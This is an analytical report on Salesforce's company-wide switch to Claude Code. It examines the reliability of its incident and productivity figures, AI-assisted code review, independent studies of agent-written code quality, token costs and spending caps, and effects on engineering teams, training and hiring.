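Salesforce's incident figures come from Engineering 360. This platform combines records from Git (which stores the history of code), the personnel system Workday, and the company's internal platforms. An engineer may have a different user name in each, so Engineering 360 first links those names to one person.

Nimmagadda, Narayanan and Gangavarapu report in *How Engineering 360 Unified Operations at Scale and Reached 80% Adoption* that before Engineering 360, teams needed up to 40 separate tools for a basic engineering review, and the tools defined the same terms differently. Their team received hundreds of requests for metrics and settled on 150, each with a clear definition and a decision it could inform. About 80% of engineering managers now use the platform every month.

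This is mildly reassuring, because managers who use the numbers in their own reviews have a reason to complain when the numbers are wrong. The platform also predates the switch to Claude Code by well over a year. *Engineering 360 Dashboard*, an earlier account by Nyberg, Nimmagadda and colleagues, said the platform could handle up to 90 billion records and kept track of reorganizations, which otherwise make it hard to compare teams over time.

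Salesforce hasn't published its definition of an incident, however, or said whether it used the same one for both Aprils. Tallapragada wrote that Engineering 360 had "a clear answer" to the question of what breaks when a company pushes AI this hard. The platform can show that incidents fell while AI use grew, but finding out why requires comparing teams. In June, Nimmagadda and colleagues still listed measuring AI-driven productivity as a challenge for the platform's next stage.

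### What one month of incidents leaves out

A count of incidents gives a five-minute fault and a worldwide outage the same weight. On 16 September 2026, during Salesforce's annual conference, customers in the United States, Europe, India and Japan lost access to parts of Salesforce's software. International Business Times' *Salesforce Suffers Global Outage on Day Two of Dreamforce as Stock Slides* (2026) reports that the trouble began around 7:50 UTC. Engineers tried restarting the affected systems, but that didn't work. They then found that requests were piling up while waiting for an internal login service, and began rolling out a fix by 10:56.

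A month later, some customers of Tableau Cloud, Salesforce's data visualization service, couldn't load their dashboards "following a recent release". Pingoru lists that fault as minor, but a simple count of incidents would give it the same weight as the September outage.

Salesforce's explanations of these two failures don't mention AI, and the phrase "a recent release" doesn't show who or what wrote the faulty code. Both failures also happened months after April, so they don't contradict the 5%. Salesforce posts its service disruptions publicly, so an outsider could roughly check the figure by comparing the number and severity of the notices for April 2025 and April 2026.

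Faults that take time to appear are a bigger problem for the rates in the first text. Suppose a company merges 1,000 pull requests in March and 1,500 in April, and that one pull request in 100 causes an incident exactly a month later. April then has 10 incidents, all from March's code, and 1,500 pull requests, so its apparent rate is 0.67%. That is a third below the true rate of 1%, only because output is growing. Salesforce was in a similar position, since it gave Claude Code to all its engineers shortly before or during the month it measured. Not all real faults take a month to appear, so the distortion would be smaller than in this example.

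Bugs may take longer still to reach the statistics. Salesforce's *How AI Reduced Customer Bug Triage from Nearly a Year* says engineers used to review each customer bug by hand to find its cause and classify it. Salesforce hasn't said whether bugs had to go through that process before they were counted. If they did, many of April's bugs would have been missing from the figure it published on 12 May.

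The incident count can also miss security flaws, because a flaw that would let a stranger read a customer's records causes no incident until someone exploits it. Code that is hard to change causes no incident either, but it makes each later feature take longer to build.

Later figures would help with most of this. In September, Salesforce updated its figures for work items, pull requests and Effective Output to July, but gave none for incidents or bugs. So the only published evidence on quality is still from April, at the very start of the rollout.

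### Catching errors before release

At Salesforce, agents test their own code for errors, and then a human reviews it. Human review was under strain before Claude Code became the main tool. In the December post, Salesforce said AI had made code review "harder, not easier". Reviewers had more code to read, and its subtle bugs and security holes required a different kind of attention than human mistakes do.

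In January, Appajodu and Boyapati reported that the volume of code had risen about 30% and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 changed lines. Reviews took longer every quarter, except for the largest pull requests, where review time leveled off or fell. They took this as a sign that reviewers were no longer properly engaging with the biggest changes. This was an unusually frank admission, and it came when Salesforce's output had grown far less than the 79% it reported for April.

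Salesforce's answer was PRizm, an AI tool that examines each pull request before a person does. It grew out of one engineer's suggestion that AI could explain changes in a logical order. Suppose an agent adds the preferred language field from the earlier example and changes 24 files. A reviewer would normally see them as a list of files, with the database change far from the email code that depends on it. PRizm analyzes the change like this:

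1. It starts when someone opens the pull request and works in the background, for up to five minutes on a large one.
2. It divides the code into pieces without cutting functions in half, then groups the pieces by purpose, such as "store the language" and "choose the email template".
3. It merges groups that depend on one another, so the reviewer can read related changes together.
4. It looks up the work item, earlier pull requests and past defects to find out what the change should do and what has gone wrong before.
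5. It comments on particular lines, suggests repairs and gives its reasons, so the reviewer can judge whether a warning is right.

PRizm also learns from incidents in running services that a review should have prevented.

This seems sensible, because it saves the reviewer's attention for the parts that need judgment. But a clear summary also makes it easier to approve a change without reading it. Salesforce has published no figures on how many bugs PRizm finds, how many it misses or how often its warnings are wrong. It also hasn't updated the review times since January. Newer figures would show whether people are again spending longer on the largest changes.

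### Research on the quality of agents' code

Independent studies are less favorable than Salesforce's figures, though they don't all agree. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) compared merged pull requests by agents and by people in the same repositories. Within 30 days, 4.5% of the agents' pull requests needed a repair that the researchers could verify. The odds of such a repair were 1.62 times those for human pull requests, which would put the human figure at roughly 2.8%. Half of the repairs in the 30 days came within the first week.

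If Salesforce's code had become 1.62 times as likely to fail while pull requests rose 79%, incidents from new code would have almost tripled (1.79 × 1.62 = 2.9). Total incidents did not increase nearly that much. Salesforce's tests and reviewers may catch more bugs than those of an average public project. Most of the repairs in the study also probably fixed small bugs that would never have caused an incident, in which case the study and Salesforce's count can both be right.

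Agents look better when measured by reverts, where a team withdraws a change completely. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined 37,623 pull requests by people and five commercial agents, including Claude Code, from December 2024 to July 2025. Teams reverted 6.1% of the pull requests written by OpenAI's Codex, about half the human rate, but the results differed between agents. At the firm that doubled its pull requests, He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes reverted.

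The same research found that agents' code was less likely than human code to contain warning signs of a security problem, such as a password written into the code (an odds ratio of 0.63). But *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which AI-generated code was more prone to vulnerabilities, and one in which it had 63% more "code smells", patterns that suggest poor design. Some of the disagreement is probably because the studies cover different tools and years. Results for agents from early 2025 are also weak evidence about the agents Salesforce used in April 2026.

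*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that Google's 2025 DORA survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals associated greater use of AI with faster but less stable software delivery. The respondents' companies may have differed in many other ways, so this doesn't show that AI caused the instability. Still, Salesforce's combination of much more output and steady incidents looks better than the usual experience.

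The most worrying results are about agents building on other agents' code. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tested four leading models on a second task that built on a first change made by either an agent or a person. Across four sets of test problems, the success rate was more often lower when the models started from an agent's change. Standard measures of code quality didn't explain the difference well. The clearest sign was that the agent's code behaved slightly differently from the human version, in ways that mattered only later.

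For example, an agent might write a function that rounds every price down and still pass every test because none checks the rounding. If the agent then reuses that function to add up an invoice, it gets the total wrong. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) documents a failure of this kind, in which an agent solved a task when it started from the developers' code but failed when it started from its own, because it reused its earlier faulty logic. The study covered 1,996 such pairs. In two-thirds of the cases where agents continued from their own work, the code failed some earlier tests before the new task began.

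These experiments left out the human reviewers and continuous corrections that Salesforce relies on, so they probably exaggerate the danger there. They still identify a problem that April's incidents couldn't have reflected, because nothing had yet been built on most of the code Claude Code wrote in the rollout.

It is less clear who does the later work. *Who Finishes the Job?* found that 69.6% of the verified repairs to agents' pull requests were written by the same agent that wrote the pull request. But *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that people made almost nine in ten of the later commits that modified agents' code. Both can be true because many modifications are not repairs. For example, a person might change an agent's function to support a new currency even if it had no bug.

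According to that study, results depend heavily on the project and the method. In one project, developers later modified 17.2% of the lines an agent had written under human supervision and 93.2% of the lines humans had written. In another, the figures were 73.3% and 1.3%, although the agent figure was based on only 30 lines.

### Hotz and Karpathy on agents' code

On 24 May 2026, twelve days after the Salesforce announcement, the programmer George Hotz argued in *The Eternal Sloptember* that adopting agents would be "one of the most costly mistakes in the field's history". He had used them for six months, including on tinygrad, his machine-learning software. He found that an agent makes nearly all its progress at the start, and the programmer then keeps asking for finishing touches but never quite gets them. Each time, he suspected he could have done the job better and faster by hand.

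Hotz mainly argues that mistakes become harder to detect as models improve. A model learns to produce text that resembles good code, so its mistakes increasingly resemble good code too, and reviewers can no longer treat tidy code as a sign of a careful author. He expects large organizations to suffer most, because they notice mistakes slowly and their weakest programmers, who check their work least, can now produce ten times as much of it. He accepts that agents are very fast for prototypes.

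Salesforce is the kind of organization Hotz had in mind, but its steady incident count is only weak evidence against him, because he predicts faults that people fail to notice, and a few weeks of incidents can't reveal those. His own evidence is also limited. He didn't time his work with and without agents, and METR's first trial showed how badly developers can misjudge their speed.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, is far more enthusiastic but has a similar complaint. In a talk published as Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he called agents' code bloated, repetitive and brittle, and said, "It works, but it's just really gross." When he asked models to make a small program as simple as possible, they couldn't. He suspects that training rewards working code but gives little or no reward for elegance, and he sees nothing fundamental that would stop AI companies from changing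 this.

Karpathy also described a mistake that matters more than ugly code. His app let people sign in with a Google account and buy credits through the payment service Stripe. The agent matched payments to accounts by email address, so anyone who used different addresses for the two would have paid and received nothing. A test that used one address for both would have missed the mistake. Karpathy concluded that people must still decide the design, such as giving each user a permanent ID. He uses the term "agentic engineering" for working faster without lowering the standard of professional software. He made this criticism shortly before joining Anthropic, which now gives him an interest in the success of agents.

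An OpenAI developer known as "roon" agrees with much of what Hotz says. According to The Decoder's article on Hotz's post, roon had already predicted that AI would make mistakes bad enough to take down whole systems, and that the bugs would be hard to find but developers would eventually fix them. An eventual fix is little comfort to a company like Salesforce, whose customers can't work while they wait for it.

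A better reply is that human review may not be the best defense. Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, reports seeing heavy testing without review produce much higher quality than any process that relied on review. One such testing technique is fuzzing, which feeds a program many unexpected inputs to see what breaks. In Karpathy's app, a fuzzer that tried random pairs of email addresses would soon have found a payment with no matching account, as long as someone had specified that every payment must reach one. Luu's evidence is personal experience at a company that was unusually good at testing, so other companies may not get the same result just by dropping review.

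On 24 November 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Ship, a test service in which agents review pull requests, repair them and can approve them. Anthropic warns that the service may "miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues" (Kobie, 2026, *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*). To let agents approve code alone, Salesforce would have to drop its rule that a person reviews every pull request.

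## What "no token limits" meant and what it cost

Salesforce pays for the tokens used to test an agent's work and correct its mistakes. In the May announcement, Salesforce said it had "removed all token limits" for its engineers, which could refer to any of four limits.

| Limit | Who sets it | What happens at the limit | Did Salesforce remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each user | Employer | The engineer asks for more or waits for the next month | Almost certainly |
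| Company budget | Employer | Managers find more money or cut use | Unclear |
| Rate limit, in tokens per minute | Anthropic | Requests fail until a little later | No, because Anthropic controls it |
| Context limit | The model's developer, though a customer can choose a lower one | Claude Code summarizes the session, or the engineer starts a new one | No |

Tallapragada wrote that the aim was to remove "every last piece of friction" between engineers and their tools. This suggests that "no token limits" meant no cap on each user, because an engineer who reaches a cap has to stop working, while a company budget mostly concerns managers.

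Salesforce hasn't said how high the old caps were or how many engineers reached them. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) drew on conversations with more than 50 business customers of AI companies and found that at many of them, most employees use far less than their limit. If Salesforce was similar, lifting the caps directly affected only its heaviest users. Other engineers may still have used more tokens if they took the change as encouragement.

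### How one session uses two million tokens

A model has no memory between steps, so Claude Code sends it the whole context again each time the agent acts. If the agent reads a file in its second step, Salesforce pays for that file again in every later step.

The phone number repair can serve as an example. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had a list price of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to The Next Web's *Salesforce expects to spend $300 million on Anthropic tokens this year*. Suppose the agent starts with 10,000 tokens of context and each step adds 2,000, of which the model writes 500 and the rest come from files and tests. A session of n steps then uses:

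input tokens = 10,000 × n + 2,000 × n(n − 1)/2

| | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost at list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chat answer about pasted code | 5,000 | 500 | $0.04 |
| Agent, 10 steps | 190,000 | 5,000 | $1.08 |
| Agent, 40 steps | 1,960,000 | 20,000 | $10.30 |

The 10-step session uses about 35 times as many tokens as the chat answer. That is slightly above the research firm Gartner's estimate of 5 to 30 times for agents, as reported by Fortune (2026). The 40-step session has four times as many steps but costs nearly ten times as much, because the history it resends keeps growing.

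Real bills should be lower. Anthropic charges much less for repeated text it has recently cached. If repeated text cost a tenth of the normal price, the 40-step session would come to about $1.90. Large customers may also negotiate discounts, and Salesforce hasn't published what it pays.

### $300 million for Anthropic

In May 2026, soon after the rollout, Benioff projected on the All-In podcast that Salesforce would "probably use $300 million of Anthropic this year", Quartz reported. The Next Web described the money as almost entirely for coding and noted that neither company had confirmed the figure in official disclosures.

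$300 million divided among 15,000 engineers is $20,000 each for the year, or about $1,700 a month. At list price without a caching discount, that would pay for about 160 of the 40-step sessions a month, or seven or eight every working day.

Huang and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation, which puts average Claude Code use at $150 to $250 per developer per month, with only 10% of users spending over $30 a day. The Salesforce average would be about $80 per working day, so a typical engineer there would be in the top 10% of users by spending.

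Salesforce's engineers may use that much, since the company wants them to run teams of agents. But some of the money may pay for other uses, such as Slackbot, an assistant in Slack that Salesforce says runs on Claude for both its employees and its customers. If a third of the $300 million went to uses like that, the engineers' average would fall to about $1,100 a month. On the other hand, spending was presumably lower before the spring rollout, so the later months would have to be well above average for the year to reach $300 million. Salesforce hasn't published its actual spending.

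### When the tokens pay for themselves

The simplest test compares the cost of the tokens with the cost of the engineer:

break-even gain in output = yearly token cost per engineer ÷ yearly cost of the engineer

Salesforce's average cost per engineer isn't public, but a figure from Uber gives a rough idea. Willison (2026), in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, cites Levels.fyi's median pay package of $330,000 a year for Uber's software engineers in the United States. Spending $20,000 on tokens adds 6.1% to that. If an engineer's work is worth what the company pays for it, the tokens are worth their cost once the engineer gets 6.1% more useful work done. Including benefits and office space in the cost of an engineer would lower this threshold. For an engineer in a lower-wage country who costs $100,000, it would be 20%.

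At American pay, this target is easy to reach if AI helps at all. The 20% gain that Benioff reported in December 2025 would be worth $66,000 a year per engineer. The target would be much harder to reach if Salesforce resembled the companies that Chen and Stratton studied, where coding agents did not significantly increase the number of resolved issues.

The calculation is less useful for judging the removal of limits, because it combines the most valuable tokens with the least valuable. Suppose the first $5,000 of tokens raises an engineer's output by 10% and the next $15,000 adds only 3%. The total gain is worth $42,900, more than twice the $20,000 bill. But the last $15,000 bought only $9,900 of work, so a cap of $5,000 would have left the company $5,100 better off per engineer. To find out whether lifting its caps was worth the money, Salesforce would need to compare what its heaviest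 users produced just before and just after. It hasn't published such a comparison.

The calculation also leaves out other costs. People have to review the extra code and fix its faults, and Salesforce pays for other coding tools besides Claude. In *The AI Bill You're Not Watching*, a Salesforce research article published on 1 December, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) warn that agents use company resources beyond tokens. For example, an agent that reruns thousands of tests after every small edit uses computing time that appears on a different bill.

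Some benefits are missing too, such as getting a product to customers months earlier. Extra output benefits Salesforce financially only if customers pay for it or the company can employ fewer people, which is one reason its pause in hiring engineers matters.

### The arguments for and against unlimited use

A token cap makes engineers decide whether each task is worth the tokens, often before they can know how many it will need. It can also interrupt work partway through a task. If the API migration had run out of tokens after 20 endpoints, the company might have saved a few hundred dollars while delaying a four-person team that would cost over $5,000 a day at Uber's rates.

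Tight caps also change how people work. Huang and colleagues describe an American aerospace manufacturer that allowed $250 a month, which some of its heaviest users spent in four days. At companies where Microsoft's standard Copilot chatbot is free and unmetered, employees can work out their ideas there first to save their Claude allowance. This may be sensible, but it can also take up engineering time that is worth more than the tokens saved.

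Unlimited use also encourages experiments, and a company can't know in advance which ones will be worth the money. Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, argues against rationing because a company that overspends can recover in the next quarter, but one that is left behind can't. This is a good argument for a few months of unlimited use but a weaker one for a permanent policy, since by then the company should have a better idea of which uses are worth paying for.

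The usual objection to unlimited tokens is that people waste what is free, especially when the company praises them for using it. "Tokenmaxxing" is the practice of using as many tokens as possible as a sign of productivity. Salesforce's attitude was mixed. Axios' *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company dismissed raw token use as a vanity metric and proposed counting completed work in "agentic work units" instead. But 404 Media reported that Salesforce teams competed for little trophies on an internal leaderboard of AI use, and Huang and colleagues say Salesforce and Meta had urged employees to use as many tokens as possible.

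By September, Salesforce had raised its own objection, with Krishnaprasad writing that beyond a certain point, more context makes the results worse. Each wasted token, even one relevant to the task, costs money, slows the model down and makes it worse at using the text that matters.

Suppose an engineer repairs a login page and then asks for a change to shipping costs in the same session. If the login work left 150,000 tokens in the context, each step of the shipping task costs up to $0.75 extra at the Opus 4.7 list price. The agent may also copy a convention from the login code that doesn't belong in the shipping code. A new session would avoid both problems.

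This is an argument against overloaded sessions more than against unlimited use. An engineer can use millions of tokens across many short sessions without overloading any of them, and an engineer with a monthly cap can still waste the whole allowance on one long session. Still, engineers with no cap have less reason to notice the waste. Krishnaprasad claimed that engineers who managed context well spent less and got better results faster, but gave no figures comparing them with their colleagues.

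### How Salesforce reduced the bill

In the September report, Salesforce listed six "levers" for controlling context and cost:

- **Context hygiene:** clear the session when its history is no longer useful, compress it, or branch off from it.
- **Skill libraries:** share skills so that agents don't have to work out a common job from scratch.
- **Model selection:** use cheaper models for routine work and choose the most capable ones deliberately, for hard problems.
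- **Effort calibration:** save the settings that make a model work harder for unclear, complex or high-stakes tasks.
- **Tool selection:** search for the relevant piece of code and avoid loading large amounts of it into the session.
- **Task decomposition:** split a big job among subagents.

Salesforce also automated part of this. When a session reaches 200,000 tokens, automatic compaction replaces its history with a shorter version. Krishnaprasad wrote that this alone cut spending across engineering by 24.8%, and the reduction had lasted three weeks.

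By the earlier formula, a 190-step session would grow to 388,000 tokens of context and use about 38 million input tokens in total. Compacting the history to 20,000 tokens after 95 steps would cut that total to about 21 million, or 45% less. A session that never reached 200,000 tokens would save nothing. If long sessions typically saved 45%, they must have made up more than half of Salesforce's engineering spending for the overall cut to reach 24.8%.

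Compaction can also lose important information. In the preferred language example, the engineer decided that an untranslated email should go out in English. If the summary left out that decision, the agent might later undo it. Salesforce didn't report whether the quality of the work changed after it turned compaction on.

Cheaper default models saved $864,000 in their first week. Benioff had suggested something similar in May, when he called for an "intermediary layer" that would send hard tasks to a model like Claude and easy ones to smaller, cheaper models. His projected annual spending of $300 million averages $5.8 million a week, so the saving was about 15% of that. At that rate, it would total $45 million over a year.

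The first week may not be typical, though. Engineers who found the cheaper model too weak could switch back, and a model that needs three attempts may cost more than one that succeeds on the first. Krishnaprasad reported that better prompting cut token use by 70% or more in "selective cases", with no measurable drop in quality. But Salesforce chose those cases, and he did not say that quality held up under the two larger savings.

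Even so, these are some of the more useful figures Salesforce has published, because they suggest that a good part of its unlimited spending was avoidable. Krishnaprasad didn't mention any caps on engineers, and as far as outsiders can tell, Salesforce made these savings by changing default settings and teaching better habits.

### Budgets for sales staff, and perhaps for engineers

In November 2026, Business Insider reported on an internal memo from Miguel Milano, Salesforce's president and chief operating officer. It sets monthly token budgets for three organizations: sales, customer success (which helps customers use the products) and professional services. Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026) gives the amounts:

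| Staff | Monthly budget |
|---|---|
| Technical roles in sales | $1,000 |
| Technical roles in customer success and services | $500 |
| Non-technical roles | $100 |

Milano wrote that some people had spent thousands of dollars a month in the previous quarter, but that even heavy users typically spent less than $100. The budgets therefore seem aimed at the few people who spend far more than that. Staff get a warning in Slack as they approach their limit, and a second-line manager can approve spending up to 20% over it. To spend up to three times the limit, staff must justify the expected return, and anything beyond that needs approval from the head of the organization and from finance.

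According to the memo, a team that tried the budgets was well under its limit by the second month "with no drop in output". This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from one team and Business of GTM doesn't report how Salesforce measured output.

A Salesforce spokesperson told Business Insider that there are no companywide individual token budgets and that team leaders manage AI use. This is compatible with the memo, which covers only three organizations, though its budgets apply to "every role" within them.

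The memo doesn't cover the main engineering organization, although the services group includes "forward deployed" engineers, who work directly with customers. Salesforce hasn't said whether the 15,000 engineers who build its products now have individual limits. The spokesperson's statement excludes a single company-wide rule, but the head of engineering could still have set one for engineers. A $1,000 cap would affect many of them if they really average $1,700 a month.

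Wider access may be one reason for the budgets. In August, Salesforce said it would make Claude Code and Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's product for large organizations, available to all its developers and knowledge workers. Salesforce may be less willing to tolerate careless use once tens of thousands of other employees have the same tools as its 15,000 engineers.

Salesforce's results of 2 December don't show whether the spending paid off. Xinhua reported that the operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, rose to 22.8% from 21.3% a year earlier, while net income fell 2.5%, but it didn't list spending on AI or software development separately. One quarter's share of Benioff's $300 million is $75 million, or about 0.6% of the quarter's revenue. Spending of that size could double or disappear without an obvious effect on the company's profits.

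### Caps at other companies

Uber spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. It then limited employees to $1,500 a month for each tool, so someone who uses both Claude Code and Cursor can spend $3,000 a month. That comes to $36,000 a year, or about 11% of the median pay package. Willison considers the cap a reasonable response and points out that Uber would have set the original budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become.

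Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, found the company's spending "harder to justify" because he couldn't easily connect it to a rise in useful features for customers, according to the Financial Times' *‘We created a monster’*. Salesforce has its Effective Output score to help assess what it gets for its spending, but the score mostly measures the work in the code, not its value to customers.

Competition was part of the problem at Meta. An employee built a dashboard called "Claudeconomics" that ranked the company's 250 heaviest AI users. Huang and colleagues report that Meta's staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that the heaviest user accounted for about 280 billion. At $5 per million, 280 billion input tokens would cost $1.4 million before any discount. Some employees had agents do research for hours just to climb the ranking. The dashboard closed two days after a news report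 about it, and by June Meta was reportedly reining in spending on Anthropic's and other AI tools, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026).

Other companies also ran up unexpectedly large AI bills. Fortune noted that Amazon reportedly spent $500 million on AI in a single month after giving employees uncapped access. *Microsoft Tokenmaxxing King Spent $28,000 on AI in a Single Month* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Microsoft employee who reportedly spent that amount in 28 days. Kay reported in The Information that Tesla software engineers often used thousands of dollars' worth of tokens a week before the company imposed a limit in July.

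Companies have settled on very different amounts. In this table, the Uber figure comes from Willison, the Tesla figure from Kay, the JPMorgan and Coinbase figures from Business of GTM, and the rest from Huang and colleagues.

| Company | Monthly limit or budget per person |
|---|---|
| Aerospace manufacturer (unnamed) | $250 |
| Tesla | About $870 ($200 a week) |
| Uber | $1,500 for each coding tool |
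| JPMorgan, some Claude Code users | $2,000 |
| Stripe and Workday | About $2,000 |
| Coinbase, some staff | About $2,200 to $21,700 ($500 to $5,000 a week) |

Salesforce's implied average of $1,700 per engineer is above Uber's limit for a single tool but would fit within the budgets at Stripe and Workday. Spending varies widely around that average, however, and some Salesforce engineers must spend far more. Most companies elsewhere spend almost nothing. *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* (Dina, 2026) reports that the median customer of the payments company Ramp spent $11.38 per employee per month.

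Huang and colleagues think the stories about Uber and Meta are too bleak. They blame the waste on poor incentives and lax oversight, and found plenty of worthwhile uses for the tokens. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells forecasts of AI spending, but its interviews describe a reasonable alternative to both hard caps and unlimited use. One cybersecurity company allows junior staff $800 a month and senior staff $1,600 to $4,000. A manager talks to anyone who goes over, but they can keep working.

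## What the change means for engineers' jobs

In May, Tallapragada wrote that the most important skills now are knowing how to structure problems for agents, when to delegate and when to stay involved, and how to build patterns that a whole team can reuse. In the September report, Krishnaprasad also described managing token spending as an engineering skill.

Suppose an online shop wants to let people return a gift without the buyer finding out. The engineer structures the problem by working out what the return page must hide and adding a test to check that the buyer gets no email. She lets agents write the page but decides the refund rule herself, because a mistake there would cost the shop money. Afterward she turns her instructions for hiding order details into a skill, so the next team can reuse them. Experienced engineers have long done much the same when handing work to junior colleagues.

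Mann wrote that many engineers quickly find it easier to generate code with AI than to assess its quality. Her team ran "AI camps" and weekly sessions to teach them how to assess it. Attendance at the sessions fell, and engineers began to ask less about how to get better output and more about where human judgment still mattered. Mann took this as a sign that engineers were thinking differently about their work. It could also mean that the less interested engineers had stopped coming and the enthusiasts who remained asked more advanced questions.

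Engineers' own views are harder to find than their managers' accounts of them. Krishnaprasad acknowledged engineers' doubts about the maturity curve, and Mann reported that many were asking what becoming "AI-native" meant and how they would know they were making progress. Both described these doubts as ones Salesforce had dealt with, so their accounts may understate how many engineers remain unconvinced.

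### Units of one and three people

Salesforce's engineers used to work in scrum teams, which usually have up to about ten people and finish a batch of work every few weeks. In May, Salesforce said it was trying one-person and three-person units. Tallapragada called these early experiments and had no clear answers yet. He didn't know what designers and product managers would do in the new arrangement, or whether the same unit would suit both a product and an underlying layer such as security.

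Smaller teams need less coordination. A team of nine contains 36 pairs of people who may need to agree on something, a team of three contains three pairs, and one person working with agents has no teammates to wait for. If agents write most of the code, meetings and handoffs take up a larger share of the remaining time, so removing them matters more.

In a one-person unit, only one engineer knows the code. Every pull request at Salesforce needs a human reviewer, who would have to come from another unit and learn the background first. The same problem arises if the service fails while the engineer is on vacation. Three people could cover for one another, so the three-person unit looks like the safer experiment. Salesforce hasn't published results for either, and the September report doesn't mention them.

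### How juniors become seniors

Tallapragada asked how junior engineers would grow into senior ones "if AI is absorbing much of the entry-level work". The phone number repair from the start of the May story is typical entry-level work. A beginner who does it by hand learns where the validation rules are, how the tests run and what a reviewer objects to. If an agent does the repair in ten minutes, the company gets the same fix, but the beginner may learn very little.

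Beginners could learn by checking agents' work instead, but they would be starting with the part Mann considers harder. An agent can help by explaining unfamiliar code, which many of Salesforce's junior engineers first used Cursor to do. Learning would be harder still in a one-person unit, where a beginner would have no experienced colleague to watch.

A shortage of senior engineers would take years to appear. If it takes six years to train one, a company that hired no beginners in 2025 would first miss them in 2031. Until then it would save their salaries and see no harm. It could also hire experienced people from competitors, but only while other companies are training them. *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round* (Stan, 2026) reports that Salesforce has recently hired senior engineers from Microsoft.

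Salesforce has also planned to take on 1,000 graduates and interns. How much that helps depends on how many stay on as permanent engineers. If 300 did, they would make up 2% of the engineering organization. Stan reported in August that Tallapragada, who raised the question, was leaving after 14 years.

### Which year "next year" was

In late 2024, Benioff announced that Salesforce would not hire any more software engineers in 2025. His reason was that Agentforce and other AI tools had raised productivity by more than 30%. According to The American Bazaar, Salesforce still planned to add 1,000 to 2,000 salespeople to help large customers adopt its AI products.

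Later articles give inconsistent dates for this announcement. Outlook Business dates it to 2024 in one paragraph and early 2025 in another. On 6 June 2026, Tech Times reported as news that Salesforce would not add engineers "next year", which a reader would take to mean 2027. The article gives the same reason and the same figure of more than 30% as the 2024 statement, so it is almost certainly repeating that statement.

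In more recent remarks on TBPN, an online technology talk show, Benioff described past hiring rather than future plans. IT Pro quotes him as saying he had kept engineering headcount "mostly flat". LatestLY reported on 24 March 2026 that Salesforce had hired no new engineers in its 2026 fiscal year, and Inshorts' *I’m not hiring more engineers, using coding agents* carries a similar quotation.

| Statement | Period it covers |
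|---|---|
| Late 2024: no more software engineers next year | 2025 |
| IT Pro: "I've held my engineering headcount mostly flat this year" | Probably the year to January 2026 |
| LatestLY, March 2026: no new engineers in fiscal 2026 | February 2025 to January 2026 |
| Tech Times, June 2026: no more engineers "next year" | Almost certainly 2025 |

None of these statements is a promise about 2027.

"No new engineers" and "mostly flat" can't both be literally true unless almost nobody leaves. If 8% of 15,000 engineers quit in a year, the company has to hire 1,200 to keep headcount flat. Benioff most likely meant that Salesforce added no positions, though it may have replaced people who left.

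The switch to Claude Code can't have caused the hiring freeze. Benioff announced the freeze before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and more than a year before the March 2026 pilot. At most, the switch may have helped Salesforce keep the freeze going.

Cost-cutting is another possible reason Salesforce stopped adding engineers, though AI may have made it easier to stop. Salesforce wrote in its annual report for the year to January 2026 that it was reducing operating expenses to improve its margin, and that this could include "measured hiring initiatives". Its restructuring costs, which include severance pay, were $988 million in the year to January 2024, well before its engineers had coding agents, and $586 million in the year to January 2026.

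### Headcount and layoffs up to December 2026

Salesforce had 83,334 employees on 31 January 2026. The staff section of its annual report has no separate figure for engineers, so the public figure is the round number its executives use. Benioff told TBPN he "probably" had about 15,000 engineers, and Krishnaprasad used the same number in September 2026. A figure rounded to the nearest thousand could hide a change of several hundred people.

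Salesforce's accounts fit the reported freeze on hiring engineers less well than one would expect. In the year to January 2026, research and development spending rose 9.1%, from $5.49 billion to $5.99 billion, while sales and marketing spending rose 8.2%. Salesforce attributes both increases mainly to staff costs. But if the number of engineers had stayed flat while the sales force grew by nearly 20%, as LatestLY reports, sales costs should have risen faster than research costs. Higher pay could explain some of this. So could acquisitions, including that of the data company Informatica in November 2025, because a company that has stopped recruiting engineers can still gain them by buying other companies.

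Salesforce expects sales and administrative costs to fall as a share of revenue, partly because of AI and agents, but it expects the share for research and development to stay about the same. In December, Xinhua reported that Salesforce expected revenue to grow 11% to 12% in the current fiscal year. If the share held steady, the development budget would grow at the same rate, but not all of the increase would have to go to people. Benioff's projected spending on Anthropic tokens equals about 5% of the previous year's development budget, so tokens alone could take up nearly half the increase.

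Salesforce has nevertheless laid off engineers. *Salesforce lays off more employees in new round of cuts* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the June 2026 cuts affected teams working on Agentforce, the integration software MuleSoft, and Marketing Cloud. In August, Salesforce notified two states that it would cut 133 more jobs from 5 October, with 59 in Washington and 74 in San Francisco. Stan found that the Washington list leaned heavily toward engineering and included software engineers, technical-support engineers and a senior vice president.

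Stan also notes that the state filings don't mention AI. Even if all 133 people had been engineers, they would have made up 0.9% of the 15,000. The layoffs are too small to show that agents are replacing Salesforce's engineers, but they do show that working in the department with the best productivity figures doesn't protect people from being laid off. Salesforce was still recruiting elsewhere, and *‘We remain true to our mission’* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September the company planned to increase hiring in the UK, though those hires may not be engineers.

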